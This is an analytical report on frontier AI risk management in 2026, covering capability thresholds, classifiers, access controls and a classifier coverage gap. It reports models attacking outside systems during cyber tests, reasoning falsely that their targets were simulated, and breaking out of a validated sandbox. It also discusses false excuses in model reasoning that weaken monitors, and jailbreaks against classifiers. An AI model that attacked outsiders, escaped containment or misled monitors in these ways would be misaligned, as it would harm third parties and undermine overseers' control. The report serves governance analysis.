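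Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, compared with about one run in 23,500 in the company's earlier review. In many of the earlier runs, the model probably had no real opportunity to misbehave, while AISI's agents had open internet access and a hard task that an error sometimes made look impossible. A low rate of misbehaviour in one setting is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another.

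In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the defence that the models thought everything was part of the exercise. They ran Mythos 5 in simulated copies of AISI's exercise. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The people in these copies were in fact simulated, so the experiment can't show what the model would do to a target it was certain was real. The results still make the defence a weak one, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment anyway.

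Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that its newest model had stopped by itself. But progress across the industry has been uneven. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

Capability tests had already shown that such models could break into networks, but not that they would attack outsiders for a better score. Yet a properly sealed test environment would have prevented Anthropic's break-ins whatever the models' aims. The incidents are therefore a reason not to ignore alignment, but they don't mean that developers have to solve alignment before they can protect outsiders.

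### From "very low" to "low"

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The rating concerns misaligned actions that could lead to severe harm, so it covers more than the break-ins during tests. Anthropic also disclosed in the risk report an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, and said it did not plan to release it.

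The earlier rating had stayed the same through several new models. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and it was still rated "very low" for Mythos 5 in June 2026. Even then, the rating was easy to misstate, and Anthropic (2026) had to correct the summary of the Mythos 5 system card, which had said "low". The rating changed in August because of evidence about how models had behaved, which no capability score could have supplied.

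Because the ratings are words, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the risk doubled or grew tenfold. thezvi complains that the company ultimately judges whether a new model crosses a line by "vibes", though in November he tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 was still low. His *Anthropic Risk Report* also credits the company with disclosing alarming information it could have withheld.

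### When a model can no longer be called unable

For years developers could argue that a model unable to cause severe harm is safe even if it is misused or misaligned. The same argument underlies the rule of thumb by Shevlane and colleagues.

Anthropic also applied the same argument to hidden aims. It believed that its models up to Opus 4.6 could not conceal a consistent harmful goal across the huge volume of their everyday use, so it took the absence of warning signs as good evidence that they had no such goal. Anthropic gave this reasoning less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a larger jump in ability than earlier releases. It also could not argue that the model lacked the opportunity to cause harm, since staff had given it enough access to attempt most of the harmful actions the company was worried about.

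The argument weakens as models improve, partly because they pass more tests. To show inability, a tester has to rule out every prompt, tool and number of attempts that might lead to success. OpenAI's agents pooled their discoveries across separate runs and achieved more than any one of them might have alone, so testing them singly would have underestimated them. A more capable model is also likely to be better at recognising a test, which makes its failures harder to trust when they matter most.

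If a developer can't show that a model is unable to cause a harm, it has to show either that the model won't attempt it or that other barriers will stop it. Only the first is a claim about alignment, so governing capability separately has most to offer on the second. AISI concluded in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

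But the barriers also have to improve as the models do. OpenAI's agents got through a sandbox the company had tested and validated. Monitors that read a model's reasoning are less useful if the reasoning contains false excuses. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight of AI could become harder. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

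A company can withhold a model, guard its parameters or seal off a test without knowing anything about the model's aims. Those aims matter when the company decides how much unsupervised work to give the model, because any barriers must leave the model enough access to do its job, and what happens within that access depends on how the model behaves.

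## When should a capability count as dangerous?

Danger increases gradually, but a developer must make a yes-or-no decision about whether to switch on a safeguard such as a classifier. Developers therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they call for stronger protection. A useful threshold specifies who the attacker is, how much help from the model counts, what to compare that help with, and what the developer must do once a model reaches the threshold.

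### Three companies' thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for new ones. OpenAI still uses the levels it set in April 2025: "High" for abilities that significantly increase existing risks, and "Critical" for abilities that could create an unprecedented threat. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (revised April 2026) has one "critical capability level" for CBRN weapons and one for cyberattacks.

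| Threshold | Assumed attacker | Help that counts | Baseline | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Significant help in getting and using a weapon | None stated | Classifiers, monitoring, security against theft |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replacing scarce, world-leading expertise | Best AI models of 2023 | At least the same, across more uses |
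| OpenAI, biological, High | A novice with basic relevant training | Meaningful help in creating a known threat | Tools of 2021 | Safeguards before release, security against theft |
| OpenAI, biological, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | A highly dangerous new threat, or the full production cycle by machine | Tools of 2021 | Halt development until suitable standards exist |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not specified | Removing obstacles to large-scale attacks | Tools of 2021 | As for biology, plus protection against misalignment |
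| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Anyone with a goal, or the model itself | Zero-days in many well-defended critical systems, or new kinds of attack, without human help | Tools of 2021 | Halt development until suitable standards exist |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN | People with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI | Safety case before release, security against theft |
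| Google DeepMind, cyber | Not specified | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI | Safety case before release, security against theft |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI explicitly states the 2021 baseline only for novices in biology, but it applies a similar test when deciding which risks to track.

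The baselines are all fixed in the past, which guards against the gradual increase described earlier, where each new model adds only a little to the last. They differ, though, so a model that only matched the best chatbot of 2023 would add nothing by Anthropic's standard for new weapons but might add something by the other two companies' standards.

OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars, but none of the three companies puts a number on how much help is "significant" or "meaningful". In the large laboratory trial of novices, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely. Reviewers could accept that estimate and still disagree about whether the help was significant.

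The attackers a company plans for also affect how well it guards the model itself. Google DeepMind recommends the same security for its CBRN and cyber thresholds, enough to resist insiders and well-resourced groups that don't work for a state. For CBRN weapons, it reasons that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. States might want to steal a model that is good at cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind expects automated defence to limit the damage and thinks stronger security would slow innovation too much. However, the evidence on patching earlier in the report suggests that small organisations may not have good enough defences to limit the damage.

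Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind has a formal threshold that a model could cross by helping with a nuclear weapon. OpenAI studies nuclear risk but has no formal threshold for it. Anthropic has no separate nuclear threshold, although its threshold for automated research mentions weapons development as a field where rapid progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests that threshold only on AI research.

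### Cyber, with and without a line

Anthropic's table has no cyber row either. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) points out that the February 2026 rewrite removed nuclear and radiological risks and all references to cyber operations without explanation. Cyber had never been a formal category, only an ability under "active assessment". Williams and Freund speculate that Anthropic may now consider these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which would fit the policy's focus on existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

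Six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, largely because of its hacking ability. OpenAI did have a cyber threshold, and it released the first model to reach the highest level, Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level, and OpenAI released the model two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the protections.

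The 2025 framework called for halting development at the Critical level until OpenAI specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, objected that the company had not yet worked out those safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, when Astra may already have reached it, OpenAI was still promising the update. It worked out the safeguards over several weeks while delaying parts of Astra's development and release.

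So having a cyber threshold did not determine whether a company released its model. It required OpenAI to compare its evidence with a definition it had published 16 months earlier, which outsiders can check. Anthropic's decision may have been more cautious, but nobody can tell from its policy how capable the next model would have to be for the company to withhold it.

### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

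In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), a model crossed the threshold for new weapons if it could "significantly help" attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. On 26 May, Anthropic changed this to a model that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to such weapons. To cross the new threshold, a model must enable a well-funded team to do everything from designing the agent to spreading it, where the team would otherwise have needed to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

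Anthropic also lowered the amount of harm required. The February threshold was for weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the current one includes weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19's. The current threshold therefore covers more weapons, but it also requires much more help from the model.

In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell below the new threshold because it could help expert teams but not replace the scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic concluded in its August risk report that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but still do not meet the threshold. Significant uplift might have been enough under the February wording, but this is uncertain because that wording also required a worse catastrophe.

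Little of the protection Anthropic promises depends on whether a model crosses the threshold. If one does, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security against theft by capable states, but does not promise to do so alone.

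Anthropic (2026) justifies the change by saying that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern", and there is a good argument for that. A textbook or a capable research assistant can significantly help an expert team, so any model that is useful to biologists might cross a threshold defined by significant help. As in the earlier five-step example, help matters most at the step that holds the attacker back. The new wording identifies that step, the team's resources and the baseline, which gives reviewers specific points to debate.

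But a model can be dangerous long before it replaces an expert. Suppose a team has a 2% chance of success alone and a 20% chance with a world-leading specialist. A model that raises its chance to 10% has made success five times as likely without substituting for the specialist. The requirement that the team be able to do the whole job could also miss a model that supplies the missing design expertise while the team still struggles with production.

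The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic raised the amount of help required just as its models were becoming good enough to meet the old standard. This doesn't prove that it raised the threshold to avoid crossing it, and that motive is less likely because crossing it has only minor consequences. But the current threshold works better as a description of one especially bad situation than as the point at which to start worrying about expert teams. A lower threshold alongside it would help. Google DeepMind added one to its own framework in April, a "tracked" level for CBRN help that could lead to significant but not severe harm.

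### What should a line be based on?

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the easiest basis to measure. A developer knows it before the model is finished, which is why some laws use it to decide which companies have duties. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold or six months of other improvements had accumulated. Effective compute also accounts for more efficient methods, so tripling both computing power and efficiency counts as a ninefold increase.

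Training compute can indicate which models need testing, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before. Two models trained with the same compute can also differ greatly in biological capability if one developer removed dangerous material from the training data.

Test scores measure ability more directly. OpenAI sets "indicative" scores in advance and may investigate a model more closely if it reaches one. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to leave room for progress before the next full assessment. Setting the score beforehand makes it harder for a company to explain away an unwelcome result. In 2024, Anthropic stopped using predefined tests as the deciding factor because they could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. It instead required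 a reasoned case that a model was far enough from the threshold.

OpenAI's assessment of Astra shows how quickly test scores can stop being informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only that summer. The flaws were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

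Experts then directed Astra to attack a well-defended browser and operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. The Critical definition requires such attacks on "many" well-defended critical systems, but OpenAI's published evidence covers only a few, so somebody had to judge that the ability would extend to others.

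Expert judgement can take account of such things, but it depends on who is judging. In February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like". Companies also have an interest in the result. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a line, because doing so could trigger expensive protections or even a pause. An independent reviewer would have less reason to avoid that conclusion. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its management, can now demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it had not asked for one by mid-August, according to The Next Web.

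Evidence of real misuse depends least on guesses about what attackers might do. When Google DeepMind decides how strong its safeguards must be, it considers how often people have tried to misuse comparable models and how much harm resulted. This works fairly well for cyberattacks, which are frequent enough to count, but relying on past misuse could be disastrous when the risk is a pandemic, because a few years without one are weak evidence of safety. Even if AI gave attackers a 50% chance of causing a pandemic each year, there would be a 6% chance of four years passing without one.

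Compute and test scores are most useful as warnings, because they are available early and hard to dispute. Experts have to make the final decision, preferably ones whose employer does not want to sell the model. Records of misuse can show that a danger threshold was set too high, but for the worst harms no one should wait for that evidence.

### When a rival already offers the same help

Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer can argue that releasing it adds little risk because attackers can already get the same help from a competitor's model. All three companies allow this argument. Google DeepMind accepts that a release adds less risk if an equally capable public model has weaker safeguards, and may relax its recommended security for the same reason. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms the rival's release, finds that the change would not meaningfully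 increase the overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic must publish its comparison with competitors, the benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in Anthropic's decision, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve.

The reasoning can be correct for each company and still produce a bad result for everyone. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and protecting a model costs $50 million a year. The first unprotected model adds a 0.1% yearly chance of a $100 billion loss, or $100 million of expected harm a year. Each further unprotected model adds only 0.04%, or $40 million, because most attackers already have what they need.

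If two of the models are unprotected, protecting the third would cost its developer $50 million and prevent $40 million of harm, so the developer leaves it unprotected too. All three developers can reason this way. If they do, together they cause $180 million of expected harm a year, which they could have prevented for $150 million.

With the same figures, if all three developers start with safeguards, each has good reason to keep them, because the first to drop them would save $50 million but add $100 million of harm. Once one has dropped them, the second and third would each add only $40 million of harm by following, which is less than the $50 million each would save. A single careless company can therefore lead the whole industry to drop its safeguards, even if the others have their facts right and care about all the harm they cause.

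OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival slows this process but doesn't stop it. If every company keeps its safeguards slightly above the weakest competitor's, they can all end up close to the weakest.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't. Anthropic now replies that if it paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It calls this a collective action problem, one that no member of a group can solve alone. It said the situation had not arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

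Competition is a much better reason to keep training than to drop safeguards. A company that stops training for a year could fall behind, but it can keep a filter against biological weapons and still train its next model. The filter uses some computing power and frustrates some biologists. Anthropic makes this distinction in its policy, promising to keep its current protections against known biological and chemical weapons regardless of what its competitors do. Even the argument against pausing depends on the company being safer than those that would overtake it, which each company can believe about itself.

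Anthropic has promised to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong protections that it has yet to match. Both promises apply only to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, so a model that crossed only the biological thresholds would not trigger either.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the loss of the pause commitment, since it makes releases with unacceptable risks more likely, but they became more positive on closer reading. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy already contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", but the second version widened it to cover cases where a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent protections. Keeping both the commitment and the clause would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk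 was small even when it wasn't. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do.

They also conclude from Anthropic's reasoning that if no company can solve the problem alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds every company. In the example above, a rule requiring all three developers to protect their models would leave society $30 million a year better off, and none of the developers would have to trust the others.

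### Protection before proof

A developer can also start protecting a model before it knows whether the model has crossed a threshold, which is called precautionary activation. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did it with Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every agentic use of the model. It confirmed the level 25 days later. If it had waited for confirmation, Astra would have stayed under weaker controls during that time, soon after other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face.

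Google DeepMind's alert thresholds serve a similar purpose, and the company says it routinely applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Precautions cost money and inconvenience users. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that the company's new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. At that rate, a developer that spends $250 million a year on monitored computing would spend another $50 million on monitoring. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

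Whether this is worth it depends on the chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Suppose protection costs $50 million a year, and an unprotected model past the threshold adds a 0.1% yearly chance of a $100 billion loss. If the model has certainly crossed it, the expected loss is $100 million a year. If protection would prevent all of that, it pays when

chance of having crossed > cost of protection / (added yearly chance × loss)

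= $50 million / (0.001 × $100 billion) = 0.5.

The developer should protect the model if it is more likely than not to have crossed the threshold. The answer changes a great deal with the assumed loss:

| Assumed loss | Expected yearly loss if the model has crossed | Chance of having crossed at which protection breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 million | Protection costs more even at 100% |
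| $50 billion | $50 million | 100% |
| $100 billion | $100 million | 50% |
| $500 billion | $500 million | 10% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | 5% |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | 0.5% |

A developer should act on even a small suspicion that its model could help someone build a weapon as damaging as COVID-19, which cost the world economy trillions of dollars. For a costly but limited cyberattack, it might reasonably wait for better evidence. The expected loss also depends on how much the model raises the yearly chance of an attack, and a tenfold change in that increase matters as much as a tenfold change in the damage. Nobody has measured the increase for a biological attack, so two experts who agree completely about a model's test results could still disagree about whether it needs safeguards.

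"Cannot rule out" is too vague a trigger for this decision. It could mean a 1% chance or a 60% chance, and with a $100 billion loss, only a 60% chance would justify the cost. Because testers can almost never rule out an ability completely, a company that took the phrase literally would protect every capable model at full strength. Companies could avoid this by publishing a rough probability and the size of the loss they have in mind.

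The calculation also assumes that protection works perfectly. If it prevents only half the expected loss, every break-even chance in the table doubles, and a $100 billion loss would justify protection only if the model were certain to have crossed the threshold. Real protection can have large gaps. The Next Web reports that until April 2026, the classifiers Anthropic introduced with Opus 4 did not run on the platforms its contractors used, though the company found no clearly concerning misuse when it checked.

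A developer also might not bear the full loss. If a court could make it pay at most $10 billion of a $100 billion catastrophe, its expected loss would be $10 million a year, and $50 million of protection would look to the developer like a waste of money even if it were certain that the model had crossed the threshold.

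## Can access to a dangerous capability be controlled?

Developers can limit access to a closed model fairly well, because it runs only on servers they control. They give up most of that control when they release an open-weight model. An ability that first appears in a closed model tends to reach an open-weight one some months later.

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes five safeguards that developers now use. Two of them, filtering the training data and training the model to refuse harmful requests, change the model itself. Another two, monitoring and access control, operate outside it. The fifth, testing before release, helps developers decide how strong the others need to be. Developers also have to protect the weights (the trained parameters) from theft, since a thief could run the model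 without any monitoring.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little evidence on how well these layers work in everyday use, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose. Most available numbers come from the companies' own tests.

### Protections inside the model

A developer can filter dangerous material, such as research on making pathogens more harmful, out of the training data. This is the hardest protection to undo. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) compares the effort needed to change each kind of control and finds that only well-resourced groups with access to the whole training process could redo the filtering and retrain a model from scratch. But someone can teach the model the missing facts afterwards or put them in a prompt. Filtering therefore protects less when the model can search the web.

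Filtering also removes knowledge that honest users want. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, recommends filtering out much of the research on biological hazards, but says a developer can't minimise risk and maximise usefulness at the same time. The trade-off is probably worse for hacking, because it draws on the programming skills that customers pay for.

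Developers can also try to remove specific knowledge from a model after training, which researchers call unlearning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists it alongside data filtering as a common measure. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists effective unlearning as an open problem.

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge. Developers search for prompts that get past the refusals, then train the model to refuse those too. Casper says the most advanced versions of this training usually take more than a million hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that run AI models).

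### Classifiers

A classifier is separate from the main model, so a developer can improve it without retraining that model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds one. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules about what to allow and what to block, and develop training data from it. They then train the classifier, a smaller AI system, on that data. When the classifier detects a restricted request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic includes a safety margin, so the classifier also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

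Anthropic had encouraging test results when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. It reported that the model complied with none of the single harmful requests about cyberattacks that an outside partner tried, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Outsiders who were offered rewards for weaknesses found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, though AISI had made progress towards one in a brief trial.

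Before the end of the month, a jailbreak had led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic had suspended access to the model. Fable 5 was back by 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The episode shows that 1,000 hours without a successful jailbreak proves little. thezvi writes that AISI seems much better than Anthropic's other testers at finding new jailbreaks, and doubts that even AISI is close to the limit of what is possible.

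An attacker can keep repeating a technique that fails 99% of the time until it works. But each failure triggers the classifier, so the developer has a good chance of noticing the account. Anthropic says it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones take enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

### Monitoring, identity checks and security against theft

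Account monitoring looks for patterns across requests. A person planning a cyberattack can divide the work into questions that each look harmless, so a classifier that checks one question at a time may miss the plan. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It promises not to train new models on this data and to log every time a person views it.

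A thief may also use a customer's stolen access key to attack that customer. Anthropic has seen such attacks and caught several only by comparing many requests over time, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name. Such comparison requires storing requests, so an organisation with strict rules against outside storage of its data must accept this storage or do without the model.

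Monitoring also depends on how much traffic is checked. Anthropic's monitors for internal use examine some types of traffic in full but only 0.2% of others. According to the blog post, the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If that sampling is random, a series of 100 requests has an 18% chance of having at least one examined.

Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, and they let a developer give some customers more freedom than others. Suppose 10,000 people apply for unrestricted access and ten of them are malicious. A check that rejects nine of the ten and 5% of the honest applicants would still admit one attacker, and it would shut out about 500 honest people. The developer therefore has to keep monitoring the accounts it approves.

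An identity check also can't establish who is using an approved account or key. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic was withholding from the public, with no classifiers blocking biological content. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. According to The Next Web, the contractors did not reach the model weights or any customer data.

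Protecting the weights matters more than protecting any one account, because someone who stole them could remove the model's refusals and run it indefinitely. Anthropic requires two people to approve access and limits how fast data can leave its systems. If a model's weights filled two terabytes and the limit were ten megabytes a second, copying them would take more than two days, which gives security staff time to notice.

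These protections are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. Anthropic says they are not designed to stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders, and that no frontier developer currently meets that standard. It also expects theft to become more attractive as companies block easier ways to access a model's abilities.

One of those routes is distillation, in which someone trains another model on the first model's answers. The copy could have some of the same dangerous abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic therefore shortens and rewrites some of the reasoning that Fable 5 shows to users. When the company tested this, models trained on the altered text improved clearly less in coding and cyber skills than models trained on the original, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic describes these defences as "not yet highly robust".

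### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights but different safeguards. Anthropic released both in June 2026, Fable to the public and Mythos to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run important infrastructure. When a task triggered Fable's classifiers, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered in its place. Anthropic reported that Fable scored about as well as Mythos on tasks that did not trigger the classifiers, and about as well as Opus 4.8 on tasks that did.

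This arrangement lets a developer sell most of a model's abilities while restricting a few. At launch, more than 95% of Fable sessions never switched to the weaker model. Anthropic can also remove some safeguards and keep others. It planned to lift the restrictions on biology and chemistry for biologists but keep those on cyberattacks, since work such as vaccine research doesn't require breaking into networks.

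Project Glasswing was the programme that first gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. It grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries by early June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Its members could then upgrade to Mythos 5. The Next Web reports that the project found 10,000 critical flaws in one month.

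Organisations can now apply for access through two programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes another route, a product called Claude Security. Business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can use Mythos 5.2 in this product to scan code for flaws and track fixes. Because Anthropic restricts the task as well as the user, it can admit more people without giving them all a general hacking assistant.

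OpenAI used a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, at first limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

### Who is shut out

Trusted access favours organisations that can easily prove who they are and what they do, such as large software companies and established laboratories. Independent security researchers and volunteers who maintain widely used programs may also have good reasons to look for flaws, but they probably find this harder to prove.

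Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued that giving a capability to only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". He welcomed Fable's public release because it let many more defenders check their own code. But Fable blocks penetration testing, in which defenders attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Organisations outside the programme could therefore use the model's general coding ability, but not all of the skills that made Mythos valuable for defence.

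Biologists had a stronger complaint, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It preferred to frustrate legitimate users for a while rather than delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules, and as a result about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. People could then ask more freely about symptoms, test results and schoolwork. But Fable still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional researchers and drug developers could not yet use it for their work.

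A better filter would not fully solve these researchers' problem, because a dual-use request does not reveal what the person will do with the answer. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Better classifiers can tell homework questions from virology questions, but information about the user is more helpful for distinguishing between virologists with different intentions.

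In early tests, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks inconvenienced users without making anyone safer.

### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic's most serious known failure of access control was a gap in coverage rather than a jailbreak. The company pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate their answers, which helps it improve the models. The classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with its stronger biological safeguards, until April 2026. In that time, about 50,000 people generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

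The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the records of what the classifiers would have flagged. Reviewers therefore had no alerts to investigate, and they could easily have mistaken the lack of alerts for a lack of dangerous requests.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating fixed answers. Anthropic later found that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even attackers in the less demanding of its two biological and chemical threat categories. It also acknowledged that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

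After discovering the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message the contractors had sent. The results, which The Next Web took from the company's August report, were as follows:

| Source of the transcripts flagged as high risk | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate safety-testing exercises | 378 |
| Everyone else | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 unexplained transcripts and a random 30 from the safety-testing exercises. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and it believes that building a biological weapon would take weeks of sustained help.

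This is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the safety testers. Their job was to ask dangerous questions, so a malicious person would have attracted the least suspicion among them. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged transcripts, finding nothing wrong in them shows only, with 95% confidence, that at most about 9% of the 378 were concerning. The review also relied on Sonnet 5 to identify the dangerous conversations. thezvi also questions the emphasis on long conversations, because an attacker stuck on one problem might need only one good answer.

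The failure differs from a weakness in the classifier, because a better classifier would not have prevented it. Let u be the share of harmful requests that reach the model by an unfiltered route, and m the share that the classifier misses when it does run. The chance that a harmful request gets through is

u + (1 − u) × m.

If 5% of harmful requests take a route with no classifier and the classifier misses 1% of the rest, about 6% get through. Cutting the classifier's miss rate to 0.1% reduces the total only to 5.1%, while closing the unfiltered route reduces it to 1%. An attacker who finds the unfiltered route can send every request through it, and improving the classifier won't stop any of them.

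The two problems also need different tests and repairs. People looking for jailbreaks attack the filter on the public product, so they could have continued for years without discovering that it was off elsewhere. To find such gaps, a company has to list every route to the model and send harmless test requests through each one to check that the filter blocks and logs them. Staff can correct a faulty setting quickly once they find it, whereas fixing a weak classifier may require new training data and more testing.

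Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. It also changed its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", because its report at the time had not considered the contractors' platforms. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Rivals may have had no such gaps, may not have looked for them, or may not have disclosed them.

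### What survives when anyone can download the model

Releasing the weights removes most of these protections:

| Protection | What happens after an open-weight release |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | Remains in the model, but users can add the missing knowledge |
| Refusal training | Users can remove it cheaply |
| Classifiers | Users can run the model without them |
| Account monitoring | The developer can't see private use |
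| Identity checks | Anyone can copy the model |
| Security of the weights | Nothing is left to keep secret |

Casper estimates that removing a model's safeguards or improving its harmful abilities costs hundreds to a few thousand dollars. Most attackers wouldn't have to do this work. He counts about 15,000 models on Hugging Face that people have retrained not to refuse harmful requests.

The developer also can't correct a mistake the way Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 and replaced its classifier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore calls for tests that include retraining by an attacker, and for ways to trace harmful models already in circulation.

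### How far behind are open models?

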